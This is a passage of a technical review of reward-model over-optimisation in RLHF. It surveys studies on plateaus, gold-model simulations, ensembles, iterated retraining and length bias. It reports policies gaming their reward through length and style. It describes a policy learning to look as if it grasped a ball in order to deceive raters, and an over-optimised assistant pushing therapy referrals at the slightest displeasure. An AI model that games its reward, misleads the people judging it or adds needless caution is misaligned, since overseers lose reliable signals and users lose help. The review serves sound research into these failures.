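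We would expect this order if reward errors set the limit, because unit tests are the hardest of the three to exploit. But the tasks also differed. Unit tests scored programs, while learned preferences scored creative writing and role-play, and a policy may take longer to learn programming whatever the reward. A cleaner experiment would train two policies on the same maths problems, one rewarded for matching known solutions and the other by a learned preference score.

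The comparison also suggests why starting with programming and maths, whose rewards are hard to exploit, might help. The policy reaches the open-ended prompts later, so it has less time to exploit the preference score before training ends. With the 25B policy, this order raised the programming score above the baseline's plateau within about 1,000 steps.

### Loss of diversity

Shen and colleagues offer two explanations. One is reward hacking, in which the policy exploits flaws in the reward. The other is that the policy's responses become too alike. The researchers found that entropy, which measures how evenly the policy spreads its probability over possible next tokens, fell continuously during training. When a policy writes nearly the same response every time, there are few differences for the reward to distinguish, and learning slows even if the reward is accurate.

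To study this, the team sampled five responses to each prompt and measured the largest edit distance between any two, the number of changes needed to turn one text into the other. They then compared how the three rewards scored prompts with similar and dissimilar responses. Rewards based on unit tests or known solutions differed widely even between almost identical responses, as expected, since a single wrong digit can ruin a solution. The generative reward model without a known solution gave clearly different scores only when the responses differed a lot.

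Shen and colleagues propose that the policy learns these coarse differences quickly from open-ended prompts, loses diversity as a result, and then has trouble learning finer distinctions. Their selection had removed high-scoring prompts in maths and logic as well as in creative writing. In one test, they put the maths and logic prompts back and performance improved slightly, which suggests that the creative writing and role-play prompts had caused the harm and that easy prompts are not harmful in themselves. High-scoring prompts seem to have caused trouble mainly where there was no known solution to check responses against, which favours reward error over difficulty as the explanation.

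The entropy measurements only partly support the diversity explanation. Compared with the baseline, the improved recipe kept responses to creative prompts more varied but made responses to maths and programming prompts less varied. Maths and programming were among the subjects that improved most, so their gains can't have come from preserving response diversity in those subjects.

### Prompts the reward model has not seen

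In *Unpacking DPO and PPO*, Ivison, Wang and colleagues (2024) had already found that extra prompts add little. They trained Tülu 2 13B, an open model based on Llama 2, with four reward models. Their standard prompts were the 60,908 in UltraFeedback, a varied collection of preference data. For a second set, they found 20,000 maths prompts and 20,000 programming prompts, mixed them with UltraFeedback and drew a random sample of the original size, so only the mixture changed.

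| Reward model | UltraFeedback prompts | Mixed prompts |
|---|---|---|
| 13B, trained on UltraFeedback | 62.2 | 61.9 |
| 13B, trained on several datasets | 61.6 | 60.9 |
| 70B, trained on UltraFeedback | 62.8 | 62.4 |
| 70B, trained on several datasets | 61.8 | 61.1 |

The average over 11 benchmarks fell slightly with every reward model, and even maths and programming scores did not improve consistently. Training on all the prompts, instead of cutting the set back to its original size, brought no further improvement. With a newer policy, Llama 3 8B, the mixed prompts lowered the average from 65.8 to 58.9 and the reasoning score from 60.8 to 40.6.

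When Ivison and colleagues trained a policy on school maths prompts from the GSM8K training set, using a 70B reward model, its GSM8K score rose from 46% to as much as 62%. Training with the full UltraFeedback set had brought the score to at most 58%. Choosing relevant prompts can therefore matter more than having many of them, at least for a single skill.

The gain depended on the reward model. With a 13B reward model trained only on UltraFeedback, training the policy on either set of maths prompts gave worse maths results than training it on UltraFeedback prompts. Ivison and colleagues suspect that the reward model generalised poorly to prompts unlike those in its training data. If so, adding prompts can hurt even when they suit the benchmark, because the policy learns from unreliable scores on unfamiliar prompts.

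They also continued one run for three passes over the same prompts. AlpacaEval 2, a chat benchmark judged by GPT-4, improved throughout, but GSM8K peaked at the end of the first pass, and IFEval, the test of checkable instructions, peaked about halfway through that pass. The policy had then answered roughly 32,000 prompts and had nearly 30,000 new ones left, so running out of new prompts did not start the decline in IFEval. The rise in AlpacaEval 2 is weaker evidence of improvement because GPT-4 also supplied the preferences used to train the reward model, so a policy that earns a higher reward is likely to score higher when GPT-4 is the judge.

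### Easy prompts or hard ones

Shen and colleagues improved results by keeping prompts with low scores, but Xiao, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Self-Play Preference Optimization*, improved them by dropping such prompts. They sampled ten responses to each UltraFeedback prompt, scored them with a reward model and treated the average score as a measure of how easy the prompt was. They then trained with direct preference optimisation (DPO) on the best and worst of five responses to each prompt. DPO raises the probability of the better response relative to the worse one, and in their experiments it used a fixed set of responses sampled before training.

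| Prompts used to train Tulu-3-8B | AlpacaEval 2, adjusted for length | AlpacaEval 2, unadjusted | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 34.4 | 36.5 | 38.8 |
| Random 30% | 33.5 | 35.5 | 34.1 |
| Easiest 30% | 38.9 | 45.8 | 40.1 |

Training on the easiest 30% of prompts beat training on the full set on every measure. Longer responses explain part of the gain, since the unadjusted score on AlpacaEval 2 rose by 9.3 points but the length-adjusted score rose by only 4.5. Adding harder prompts to the easiest 30% steadily lowered the score. Finding better responses to the hardest prompts did not help, even when the responses came from a 70B model.

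The random sample shows that the number of prompts mattered too. Training on it instead of the full set lowered the score by only about a point on AlpacaEval 2 but by nearly five on Arena-Hard, whose questions are more demanding. Judged by AlpacaEval 2 alone, two thirds of the prompts would have seemed nearly useless.

Differences between the policies may explain part of the conflict with the ByteDance results. Xiao and colleagues also tried a stronger model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which got a length-adjusted score of 34.3 with the hardest quarter of the prompts and 34.8 with an equal number of easier ones. Tulu-3-8B got 24.2 and 29.5. Hard prompts may not help a policy much if it can't yet write good responses to them, and the ByteDance policies were several times larger.

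The training method probably matters as well. PPO keeps sampling from the changing policy, so if the policy starts to exploit a flaw in the reward model early, that flaw can shape thousands of later updates. Training on a fixed set of responses produces no new samples that could exploit other flaws, so high-scoring prompts may be safer with that method.

The two teams also measured different things. The ByteDance score compares a response with a reference, while Xiao and colleagues averaged raw scores, which aren't strictly comparable between prompts. A low average might therefore reflect a prompt's topic rather than its difficulty, although GPT-4o's difficulty ratings agreed with the measure in more than 85% of a sample. Neither study supports a general rule that hard prompts are better or worse.

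### Changing prompts as the policy improves

A prompt that helps a policy improve early in training may stop helping later, so some methods rewrite prompts during training. *Scalable Reinforcement Post-Training Beyond Static Human Prompts* (Ye, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) describes one such method, called eva. It prioritises prompts where the reward model scores the policy's best response well above its average or worst one, and a language model then writes variations on those prompts. For models trained from Gemma-2-9B, eva raised the Arena-Hard win rate from 52.6% to 62.4% with an online reinforcement learning algorithm and from 51.6% to 60.1% with DPO.

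Ye and colleagues also compared eva with ordinary training on six times as many human-written prompts, and the results were similar. Since eva clearly beat ordinary training on the smaller set, the extra human prompts must have helped too. More prompts can therefore help, but this experiment was far smaller than ByteDance's. The prompts came from UltraFeedback, which has about 61,000, so the smaller set could have held only about 10,000. Going from 10,000 prompts to 60,000 may well help even if going from one million to six million does not. Training on a larger set also usually involves more updates, so the gain may not come from prompt variety alone.

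*LLM-as-a-Tutor* (Kim, Ho and colleagues, 2026) kept the number of prompts fixed at 4,000 and made prompts harder only when necessary. Before each pass, a tutor model compared two of the policy's responses to each prompt. If it could not tell which was better, it added one requirement to the prompt and matching criteria to the list used for scoring. The policy was Qwen3-1.7B, and an 8B model served as both tutor and judge.

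| Training prompts | Average on three instruction-following benchmarks |
|---|---|
| No reinforcement learning | 49.1 |
| Fixed prompts | 50.5 |
| All prompts made harder in advance | 50.2 |
| eva's selection and rewriting, adapted to this reward | 51.0 |
| Requirements added when responses are indistinguishable | 52.0 |

Modifying the existing prompts, without adding any, about doubled the gain from training. Making every prompt harder in advance worked slightly worse than leaving them unchanged, so greater difficulty was not in itself what helped. This suggests that gains can flatten even when the reward model has no flaw, because the policy's responses to some prompts are all about equally good. Kim and colleagues found that the tutor had to modify more prompts for larger policies. The added requirements trained models to satisfy several requirements at once, which the benchmarks also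 tested, so the benefit may be smaller for ordinary conversation.

However, this mechanism can't fully explain the pattern in large training runs. If a policy had nothing to learn from its prompts, its reward would stop rising too, but Hou and colleagues saw the reward keep rising. When there is nothing to learn from the prompts, normalising rewards could still turn tiny scoring errors into updates, and the policy would then learn those errors.

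### Choosing prompts the reward model can judge

Some developers now choose prompts partly for how well they suit the reward model. Apple's report *Apple Intelligence Foundation Language Models* (2025) says an accurate reward model is critical for prompts with no other source of reward. Apple used the reward model to compute a "cohesion score" for each prompt, then selected the highest-scoring prompts from each group of prompts with similar meanings.

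Amazon's *Rufus-Air* tried several sets of prompts with the same 8B reward model in its final RLHF stage. With HelpSteer3, a collection of varied and fairly complex requests, the reward rose slowly while scientific reasoning and instruction following got worse. This happened even though the reward model separated HelpSteer3's preferred and rejected responses by the widest average margin of three datasets. *Rufus-Air* concluded that the reward model could not reliably score responses to these prompts, and ruled out prompts from its instruction-following and tool-use stages for the same reason.

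HH-RLHF, an older dataset with much shorter responses, worked better, but only after cleaning. Training on all 112,052 examples noticeably worsened programming and instruction following. The team then removed examples with missing, empty or otherwise degenerate responses and trained on the remaining 75,815 prompts, with a penalty for long responses. The win rate rose from 83.1% to 89.1% on Arena-Hard's difficult prompts and from 38.6% to 53.0% on creative writing. The team's other benchmarks changed by at most 1.3 points.

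Amazon released the checkpoint from iteration 29. If each iteration used 256 prompts, as in the instruction-following stage, the policy had answered about 7,400 prompts by then, or a tenth of the cleaned set.

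## Experiments with a simulated true reward

In a real training run, nobody knows the true quality of the policy's responses at every step. Benchmarks cover only part of what the reward model scores, and frequent human ratings cost too much. If people prefer a new checkpoint to an old one 52% of the time, distinguishing that from 50% by two standard errors takes about 2,500 comparisons, and a single curve needs such a measurement at many points. Researchers therefore simulate the process, using a gold model in place of people to label the preference data and judge the policy's responses.

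A simulation also removes some of the doubts about benchmark results. A benchmark score can stop rising while the reward climbs because the benchmark is nearly solved or tests a different skill. Neither problem can explain a plateau in the gold score, because the gold score is based on the same standard that the reward model learned to predict.

### How quality rises and falls

Gao, Schulman and Hilton ran the founding study at OpenAI, *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). They simulated the true reward with a "gold" model, the 6-billion-parameter reward model from InstructGPT. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of responses, always marking the higher-scoring response as better. They held back a tenth of the pairs for testing and trained reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on the rest. They then optimised a 1.2-billion-parameter policy against each reward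 model, using either best-of-N sampling or PPO without a KL penalty.

The labels had none of the disagreement found among human raters. Even so, the gold score first rose and later fell while the reward kept climbing, and neither a larger reward model nor more preference data removed the problem. For PPO, the gold score followed

R(d) = d(α − β log d)

where d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, and R is the improvement over that policy. The constants α and β come from fitting the curve, and this β has nothing to do with the coefficient of the KL penalty, which has the same symbol. A higher α means a larger gain for each unit of distance, while a higher β means that the gain wears off sooner. The peak lies where the slope, α − β − β log d, reaches zero.

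Gao and colleagues also found that KL divergence grew roughly with the square of the number of steps, so d grows roughly in proportion to steps. The table shows an invented run with α = 1 and β = 0.5 that reaches d = 4 at step 1,000. Its reward rises by a constant 1.5 points per unit of d, because the reward in the real experiments rose almost linearly with d.

| Step | d | KL divergence | Reward | Quality |
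|---|---|---|---|---|
| 250 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 1.00 |
| 500 | 2.0 | 4.0 | 3.0 | 1.31 |
| 680 | 2.7 | 7.4 | 4.1 | 1.36 |
| 875 | 3.5 | 12.3 | 5.3 | 1.31 |
| 1,000 | 4.0 | 16.0 | 6.0 | 1.23 |

Almost three quarters of the improvement in quality occurs in the first quarter of the run. From step 500 to step 875, quality stays within 4% of its peak while the reward rises by 75%. Someone who stopped at step 875 and measured quality with a noisy benchmark would report a plateau, even though quality had peaked about 200 steps earlier. The peak is not visible in the reward curve. In this model, the plateau and over-optimisation are stages of the same process.

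Hou and colleagues' curves for MATH and LiveCodeBench have this shape up to the peak. Reward model error is therefore enough to produce such a plateau, but other causes could too, since many kinds of learning slow down. The law more specifically predicts that quality should fall if the run continues for long enough, and that a better reward model should move the peak. However, none of these simulations compared different numbers of distinct prompts, so they show what happens with more updates but not whether more varied prompts would help.

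The formula fails near d = 0, where its slope becomes infinite, implying that the first tiny change to the policy would bring an unlimited gain per unit of distance. Replacing log d with log(1 + d) fixes this, but Gao and colleagues found that the modified formula predicted the later part of the curve substantially worse. They chose the original formula by trying several, so it describes their data well but isn't derived from theory.

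For best-of-N sampling, a parabola fitted better:

R(d) = d(α − β d)

Gao and colleagues chose this law using results for N up to 1,000 (a KL divergence of about 6), and it then correctly predicted the results up to N = 60,000 (a KL divergence of about 10).

PPO moved the policy much further in KL divergence than best-of-N did for the same improvement. When Gao and colleagues plotted gold score against reward instead of KL divergence, the two methods looked much more alike, though PPO reached a higher peak. KL divergence is thus a poor way to compare how hard two algorithms have optimised. In Hou and colleagues' runs, GRPO moved the policy further than PPO but scored about the same, which is one argument that the runs were not over-optimised. Gao and colleagues' result weakens that argument, because GRPO's extra distance may not have meant that it exploited the reward model more.

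### Better reward models postpone the peak

In the PPO experiments, Gao and colleagues could use the same α for every size of reward model, while β shrank as the reward model grew. If β falls from 0.5 to 0.4 in the invented run, the peak moves from d = 2.7 to d = 4.5 and its height rises from 1.36 to 1.79. With a better reward model, the peak is therefore higher and comes later, after about 65% more steps in this case. The experiments with real reward models had not settled whether both effects occur. If the same holds outside the simulation, a developer who improves the reward model can also benefit from more policy training.

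β fell roughly logarithmically as the reward model grew, so each further reduction of the same size requires multiplying the model's parameter count by about the same factor.

Larger reward models also helped in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, a 2026 study of creative writing. Its gold model had 32 billion parameters, and the smaller reward models compared pairs of stories, either answering directly or reasoning first. With reward models that answered directly, a 4B policy reached a peak gold rating of 1,488 under a 4B reward model, 1,549 under an 8B one and 1,719 under a 14B one. Enlarging a reward model can evidently help even when it is already bigger than the policy. All three peaks came in roughly the last 40 steps of the recorded runs, too late to show whether the gold rating then declined.

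More preference data helped too. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, Gao and colleagues' reward models did little better than chance, whatever their size. Above that threshold, all of them improved with more data, and larger ones generally improved faster. α and β varied less regularly with the amount of data than with reward model size. However, *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) later found that the peak gain grew roughly with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons.

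Additional reward model training raised the gold score only when it used new comparisons. Training a reward model four times on the same 2,000 comparisons left the gold score unchanged, while training once on 8,000 raised it substantially. In policy training on mathematical problems, however, moderate reuse of prompts did little harm. The difference makes sense because only new comparisons add information about what the gold model prefers.

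### The KL penalty and the size of the policy

In Gao and colleagues' experiments, the KL penalty, the standard protection against over-optimisation, worked only as a form of early stopping. A stronger penalty made the policy stop moving sooner, but at a given distance from the starting policy, the gold score was the same with or without the penalty. The penalty also increased the training reward at a given distance, which widened the gap between that reward and the gold score. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their training settings.

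Early stopping helps a run that would otherwise go past its peak but hurts one that would not have reached it. This could explain why some results seem to conflict. *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF* describes a PPO experiment in which a stronger KL penalty raised the win rate. In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, lowering the penalty coefficient from 0.1 to 0.002 raised the peak gold rating from about 360 to about 1,120. Even with the weakest penalty in that experiment, the recorded KL divergence was below 1, so the policies had hardly changed and most of them probably stopped too early.

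Newer models show a similar effect. *Forecasting How RLHF Responds to Reward-Model Edits Before Training* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) changed the reward that a reward model gave for features such as headings and lists, then continued training the policy. The KL coefficient affected how far the policy eventually moved in response to the new reward, but not how quickly it first responded.

Gao and colleagues tried only two policy sizes, 1.2 and 6 billion parameters. The larger policy started with better responses and gained less from the same reward model. Both policies peaked at almost the same KL divergence, with almost the same gap between reward and gold score, so the larger policy did not over-optimise more.

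The 2026 creative-writing experiments were less reassuring about some reward models. With a 4B reward model that reasoned before judging, the 8B policy's gold rating peaked at about step 130 and then declined, while the 4B policy's peaked at about step 320 and the two smaller policies' peaked near the end of the run. With a reward model that answered directly, larger policies reached higher gold ratings without this early decline. Larger policies may exploit some reward models' weaknesses sooner. However, these peaks are measured in training steps and Gao and colleagues' are measured in KL divergence, so part of the difference may come from how fast the policies moved away from their starting points.

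### Test accuracy and short trials as warnings

If a reward model's errors determine when quality peaks, it would be useful to detect them before a long run. Results published since Gao and colleagues' experiments suggest that two reward models with the same loss on held-out comparisons can differ in how well they withstand optimisation. Gao and colleagues had suspected that such models would withstand it equally well, whatever mix of model size and data produced the loss, but their evidence was weak.

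In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, reward models that reasoned before answering agreed with the gold model more often on a fixed set of story pairs than those that answered directly. Yet policies trained with the direct models reached higher peak gold ratings in seven of eight matched settings. The two kinds of reward model were trained differently, so reasoning itself may not be the cause. Comparing two checkpoints of the same reasoning reward model avoids this problem. The earlier checkpoint, with 79.2% accuracy, trained a better policy than a later one with 82.3%.

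A short trial run can mislead as well. Wang and colleagues started from policies that had trained for 600 steps of 64 prompts each. By then, the reward exceeded the average score from two stronger reward models by about 0.7 standard deviations. A typical response contained about 16 headings or bold phrases and about 16 list markers. Deleting all of these and changing nothing else lowered the reward by almost half a standard deviation.

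The team then made several artificial changes to the reward model and predicted each change's effect on the gap before any further training. The predictions ranked the changes almost perfectly for the first 30 steps. By step 200, the order had reversed under two different training algorithms, so choosing between the changes after 30 steps would have led to a bad choice. Early results are not always wrong, however, since three genuine upgrades of the reward model kept their order.

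### Retraining the reward model between rounds

Since a reward model becomes less reliable as the policy moves away from its training data, developers can periodically collect new comparisons of the policy's current responses and retrain it. Anthropic had already done this with human raters by 2022. Gao and colleagues used their law to estimate the benefit. If k rounds each cover an equal share of the distance d, the final score is

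R = d(α − β log d + β log k)

In the invented run, reaching d = 4 in one round gives 1.23, and reaching it in two rounds gives 2.61. Four rounds give 4.00, because each covers a distance of 1 and adds 1.00. This calculation assumes that the constants stay the same in every round and that the distances add up. It must also fail for very short rounds, since the law doesn't hold near zero.

Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, ran four rounds in practice. In each round, the latest policy wrote two responses to each of 1,000 instructions, and a 7B gold model chose between them. The researchers then trained a new reward model of 70 or 160 million parameters and optimised a 410M policy against it for 6,000 PPO steps. They repeated nearly every variant with eight random seeds, which is more than most studies of this kind, and compared three choices:

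| Choice | Options | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Preference data | Latest round only, an equal sample from all rounds, or all rounds pooled | Pooling worked best |
| Reward | Latest reward model, a combination of all their scores, or one model with averaged weights | Similar results with the small reward model |
| Starting point for the policy | The supervised fine-tuned model, the latest policy, or a blend | The supervised fine-tuned model was most reliable |

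Pooling had its clearest advantage at KL divergences between 50 and 200. By the fourth round, it gave the reward model four times as many comparisons as the other options, so the amount of data explains at least some of the benefit. It can't explain all the progress since round one, because using only the latest 1,000 comparisons also clearly beat the first round. Comparisons of the policy's current responses therefore help more than the same number of old ones. Gold scores fell below zero at KL divergences above about 200 in the first round, but after four rounds they stayed positive under every way of combining the preference data.

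Gao and colleagues' estimate assumes that each round continues from the previous policy, so the choice of starting point matters. When Wolf and colleagues trained this way, policies that over-optimised early failed to recover, and their average gold score did not rise above zero in the third or fourth round. Their responses had become less varied, which left later training with fewer distinct responses to learn from. Blending the latest policy with its own starting point gave steady improvement, but the worst runs still did not recover. Restarting each round from the supervised fine-tuned model worked better, so the gain came from a better reward model and not from adding up distances over successive rounds.

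Most variants improved little after three rounds, and some over-optimisation remained after the fourth. Wolf and colleagues also compared the whole distribution of rewards with that of gold scores, because errors among the highest-scoring responses may not show in an average. The mismatch grew again at high KL divergence in every round. Retraining allows more useful policy training before quality falls, but in these experiments each new round added less.

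### Combining several reward models

Another approach is to train several reward models and distrust responses they disagree on. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar and colleagues, 2023) trained five reward models on the same data with different random seeds. It used a 7B gold model and, in its main experiments, reversed 25% of the labels because human raters disagree at about that rate.

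They combined the five scores in three ways: the average, the lowest score, and the average minus a penalty for disagreement. The choice can change which response scores higher. Suppose four models give one response about 2.0 and the fifth mistakenly gives it 4.5, while all five give another response 2.3. The first response has the higher average, at 2.5, so the policy would learn to exploit the fifth model's mistake. Using the lowest score or a moderate penalty for disagreement would favour the second response.

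The two cautious methods showed no over-optimisation with best-of-N sampling. They only reduced it with PPO, but adding a KL penalty of 0.01 prevented it with almost no loss of quality. A single reward model needed a penalty of 0.2 to prevent over-optimisation, and that penalty lowered quality considerably. The ensembles still helped when the reward model was larger or had more data, so developers can combine these improvements.

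Eisenstein, Nagpal and Agarwal (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, found that ensembles of reward models reduced over-optimisation but did not eliminate several kinds of reward hacking, because all the members made similar errors. Ensembles worked better when their members were pretrained separately than when they differed only in fine-tuning. Coste and colleagues' five models started from the same pretrained model and used the same data, so comparing them could reveal errors specific to one model more easily than a bias they all shared, such as favouring long responses.

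The gold score rises and then falls in more than one family of models. *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) describes the same curve with OPT models, using a 1.3B reward model, a 6.7B gold model and 15 passes of PPO.

### The same curve without a separate reward model

Direct methods such as DPO train the policy on preference pairs without a reward model. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) tested DPO and two related methods on summarising Reddit posts. They used GPT-4 instead of a gold model to compare each policy's summaries with ones from the dataset. As they allowed policies to move further from the starting model, the win rate rose and then fell. Gao and colleagues' formula fitted these win rates well, but a quadratic in d fitted them about equally well, so the results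 support a rise and fall more strongly than they support the exact formula.

The decline often began before the policy had seen all the data once. With loose limits on KL divergence, the best checkpoint came after about 25% of a single pass, and training on the remaining pairs made the policy worse. Those pairs were labelled with human preferences, unlike the prompts in ordinary policy training, so even data with new human judgements can fail to help when training keeps moving the policy away from its starting point.

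Policy size mattered more here than in Gao and colleagues' experiments. The 1B model over-optimised almost immediately, while the 6.9B model was less prone to it and showed little or no decline with one of the methods. A likely reason is that a policy trained by a direct method also serves as its own reward model, scoring each response by the change in that response's log probability, multiplied by a constant. Enlarging the policy therefore also enlarges the reward model.

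### What a gold model cannot show about people

A gold model is itself a reward model, and it makes mistakes that people would not. Gao and colleagues show the responses that best-of-N selected for the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" With N = 10, the answer was a sponge, which got a gold score of 0.48. With N = 30,000, it was a sentence about potholes as a structural weakness in roads, which counts as an improvement in the simulation because its gold score was 0.55.

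Such experiments cannot detect errors that the gold model and the weaker reward model share. If both overrate length, for example, the policy can raise both scores by writing longer responses. A simulation may therefore underestimate over-optimisation. It may also get the timing of the decline wrong, because developers check a gold model on ordinary responses and then use it to judge the unusual ones that appear late in training. The gold model for creative writing, for instance, was checked on stories written by people, where it agreed with readers' votes on 79% of pairs.

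Gao and colleagues point out that the labels people give can also differ from what they want. Raters may choose a response that only appears to be right. In an earlier OpenAI experiment, a simulated robot hand trained on human feedback learned to look as if it were grasping a ball. When a gold model stands in for the raters, these mistaken labels count as correct, so a policy that learns to deceive raters gets a high gold score.

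People also notice patterns across many responses that a model comparing two at a time cannot detect. In one creative-writing run, 94% of the stories from the checkpoint with the highest gold rating began with the same line. A different, much larger model compared 80 pairs of stories from policies trained with the two kinds of reward model. In 42 pairs, barely more than half, it preferred the story from the kind that the gold model had favoured.

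## Trained models judged by humans and other independent measures

A gold model is only a substitute for human judgment. Researchers can avoid relying on one by judging ordinary trained policies with a measure that played no part in their reward, such as human ratings or known answers.

### Two reward models from one set of comparisons

In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues at Anthropic (2022) tried a version of this check that took less work. Crowdworkers chatted with language models and chose between two responses at each turn. The researchers split the resulting comparisons in half and trained a reward model on each half. They then trained a policy against the first reward model and scored its responses with both, using the second much like a test set in supervised learning.

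The team trained policies on 137,000 prompts from the crowdworkers' conversations and 369,000 written by a language model, which was given about ten good human examples each time. Policies learned about equally fast from both kinds, so the team combined them for variety.

The two scores agreed closely until the policy had trained on about 150,000 samples. After that, the first reward model scored the policy higher on average than the second did. If this run drew on all 506,000 prompts without repeats, the policy still had more than two thirds of them left to answer when the scores diverged.

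Larger reward models stayed more reliable during training. Bai and colleagues trained policies of seven sizes, from 13 million to 52 billion parameters, each once against a 52B reward model and once against a reward model of its own size. When scored by a 52B judge, policies trained against the smaller reward models eventually performed poorly. Larger judges also separated good policies from bad ones more clearly.

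This test is too lenient because the two reward models can make the same mistakes. Suppose the first scores a response as q + s + e₁ and the second as q + s + e₂, where q is true quality, s is an error they share, and e₁ and e₂ are errors specific to each model's half of the data. Training pushes up e₁ but has no particular effect on e₂. The gap between the two scores therefore reveals e₁ but not s, although the first reward model overrates the response by s + e₁.

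The two reward models may well share many of their errors, because both learned from the same group of crowdworkers, who often preferred responses containing web links that did not work. A policy that learned to invent links could raise both scores. Bai and colleagues acknowledge that such correlated failures make the test inconclusive. They also limited responses in these runs to 32 tokens, a quarter of their usual limit, which left the policy little room to gain reward by writing more. The point where the scores diverged is therefore a late estimate of when the reward became unreliable.

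### Human ratings during training

Bai and colleagues also had crowdworkers compare policies from different points in training. The reward model's scores imply how often people would prefer one policy to another. The crowdworkers' preferences showed that the policies improved substantially, but significantly less than the scores predicted.

Part of this shortfall arose because the conversations in training and in the human test were different, not because of exploitation. During training, the policy added one response to a conversation that other models had conducted. In the human test, the policies being compared also wrote all the earlier responses. When Bai and colleagues ran the reward model on the conversations that the crowdworkers had rated, its predictions were much closer to the human ratings.

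Adding up score differences can also exaggerate progress. Suppose people prefer checkpoint B to A 88% of the time, a lead of two points, and prefer C to B by the same margin. Adding the two leads puts C four points ahead of A, which corresponds to a 98% win rate. If people prefer C to A only 95% of the time, the true lead is 2.9 points, even though both smaller comparisons were accurate. Reward model error is a third possible cause, and the ratings don't show exactly how much of the shortfall it explains.

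An average reward over all prompts can hide over-optimisation on some prompts and undertraining on others. In an earlier phase of the project, policies recommended therapy or professional help whenever a user expressed the slightest displeasure. Bai and colleagues scored the harmlessness and helpfulness prompts separately. Compared with scores in the preference data, the harmlessness score had risen to the extreme upper end, while the helpfulness score was still in the normal range. They concluded that the policy had over-optimised for harmlessness and still had more to learn about helpfulness. Training on a larger share of helpfulness prompts partly solved the problem, so the mix of prompts mattered even with the same reward model.

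### Comparisons from newer policies

The reward model was less accurate at comparing good responses. Its rankings matched human preferences for 74% of pairs from the earliest models, 70% of pairs from models that used best-of-N sampling, and 67% of pairs from policies trained with RLHF. Bai and colleagues therefore expected diminishing returns from further policy training. Good responses differ less from one another, and the preference data contained fewer of them.

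As a remedy, they retrained the reward model about once a week with comparisons from the latest policies. To check that the benefit did not come merely from more data, they tested two sets of comparisons of equal size. One had about 44,000 comparisons of responses from the earliest models, and the other had about 15,000 from each of the three kinds of model. With all other settings the same, crowdworkers clearly preferred the policy trained with the mixed set.

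This is good evidence that fresh preference data can raise the limit on policy training, and Wolf and colleagues later found a similar benefit in simulation. However, the gain may not come entirely from a reward model that had seen better responses. The two runs also used different prompts, because each took its human-written prompts from its own comparisons, and the crowdworkers had probably improved over the project.

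### A rise and fall in human preference

OpenAI had already observed a fall in quality, as judged by humans, two years earlier. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) trained models to summarise Reddit posts in fewer than 48 tokens. They trained several policies against one reward model, each with a different KL penalty, and asked people to compare the summaries with ones written by the posts' authors.

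Policies that had moved a little from the starting model wrote better summaries, but those that had moved further wrote worse ones, even though the reward model predicted continued improvement. For the policies furthest from the starting model, reward was negatively correlated with human preference. This is over-optimisation in the strict sense, and Gao and colleagues later found the same pattern using a gold model instead of human judges. But each point on the curve is a separate policy with its own KL penalty, so the experiment does not show how many prompts one policy could answer in training before its summaries got worse. The experiment also used an early version of the team's reward model.

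A flawed reward model can still be very useful. After training with one, a policy with 1.3 billion parameters wrote summaries that people preferred to the Reddit authors' own 61% of the time, compared with 43% for a supervised model ten times its size.

With 6.7B models, longer summaries accounted for about a third of human feedback's lead over supervised training. After adjusting for length, people still preferred the larger policy's summaries to the authors' about 65% of the time. The reward model was biased toward longer summaries. When people had improved a summary by shortening it, other people preferred the edited version 76.4% of the time, but the reward model preferred it only 62.6% of the time.

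### How much of the reward is length

The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) describes exploiting writing style, especially response length, as the most common form of reward hacking. Length is easy to measure, so researchers can estimate how much of a rise in reward it explains.

Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *A Long Way to Go*, trained policies from Llama-7B on three sets of preference data. They sorted responses by length into bands 20 tokens wide and compared rewards before and after PPO within each band. Any gain within a band must come from something other than length. They also trained policies without a reward model, rewarding responses only for how close they came to a target length.

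| Preference data | Average tokens before and after PPO | Share of reward gain not due to length | Win rate, learned reward | Win rate, length reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT (long answers to questions) | 100 → 230 | 2% | 58% | 56% |
| Stack (technical questions) | 203 → 257 | 53% | 58% | 59% |
| RLCD (conversation) | 59 → 94 | 27% | 63% | 64% |

The win rates are against the supervised starting model, with OpenAI models as simulated human judges. The length reward, which contained no information about accuracy, did about as well as a learned one. The judges' bias toward longer responses can't fully explain this. On WebGPT, responses trained with the length reward averaged 118 tokens, while choosing the longest of eight ordinary responses gave an average of 141 tokens and a win rate of 48%. Singhal and colleagues suspect that the KL penalty discouraged repetition, so the policy had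 to become more descriptive to reach the target length.

These results suggest one way early gains could give way to a plateau. Adding detail would improve answers that are too short, but once they are long enough, further length would raise only the reward. Singhal and colleagues compared policies before and after training, so they did not observe this change directly. Length was hard to remove from the reward. When they penalised it or left out long responses, the reward often did not rise.

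The bias varies among newer reward models. *One Bias After Another* (2026) tested five reward models on pairs of correct and incorrect solutions to school maths problems. An older model, DeBERTa, picked the correct solution 83.7% of the time when it was verbose and 49.5% when it was concise. The four newer models did better when the correct solution was concise. One of them, an 8B model from AllenAI, scored 81.2% on those pairs and 56.2% when the correct solution was verbose. Training a policy against it might therefore reward shorter responses.

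Language model judges can still encourage longer responses. In *RLAR* (2026), policies trained with GPT-5 as the judge wrote responses about 30% longer than policies whose reward came partly from fixed rules.

### When a length penalty causes a different error

Controlling length does not guarantee that the remaining reward measures quality. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct on UltraFeedback prompts with GRPO and a recent 8B reward model. One set of runs had no length penalty, and the others subtracted four or eight points from the reward per 100 tokens. They ran each setting with four random seeds for 600 updates.

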